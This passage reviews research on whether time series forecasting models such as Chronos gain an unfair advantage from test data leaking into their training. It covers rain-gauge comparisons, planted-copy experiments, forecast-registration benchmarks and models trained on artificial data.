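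Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, tried to measure the effect of this contamination in the first Chronos, a released model whose training data included daily records from some American rain gauges but not from others nearby. They compared its forecasts for about 300 stretches of data from each group, from the same years. Chronos did no better on the gauges it had trained on. After adjusting for how hard each gauge was to forecast, they found that the data were consistent with an advantage of at most 5% to 6% of the model's error score.

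They also planted copies of series in the training data of several models. The copies began to help after a model had seen them 8 to 80 times, depending on the model, and in one case they never helped. By their estimate, Chronos saw each day of the rain records only about once. This is reassuring, but rainfall is hard to predict and most days are dry. A popular data set that circulates under three names could appear in training more often than a rain gauge's records. Since neighbouring gauges record the same storms, the comparison could not detect the kind of leak that Meyer and colleagues found in Madrid.

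Some researchers avoid the problem by testing models on future data. *TS-Arena* (2025) accepts forecasts of 186 energy series only if they are registered before the outcomes exist. *Impermanent* (2026) applies the same rule to activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and EnergyBench applies it to power markets. Each test ranks models fairly but covers only one field, so none yet shows how one model performs across industries.

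Models trained only on artificial data are the most convincing answer to the concern about leakage, because no real series can have leaked into their training. TabPFN-3 is one such model, and it still beat the specialist network in all three electricity markets. Lipiecki and Weron also ran a version of Chronos-2 trained only on artificial series. Its error was 2% lower than the ordinary version's in Germany, 1% lower in Poland and 2% higher in Spain, so training on real data, leaked or not, made hardly any difference on these prices.
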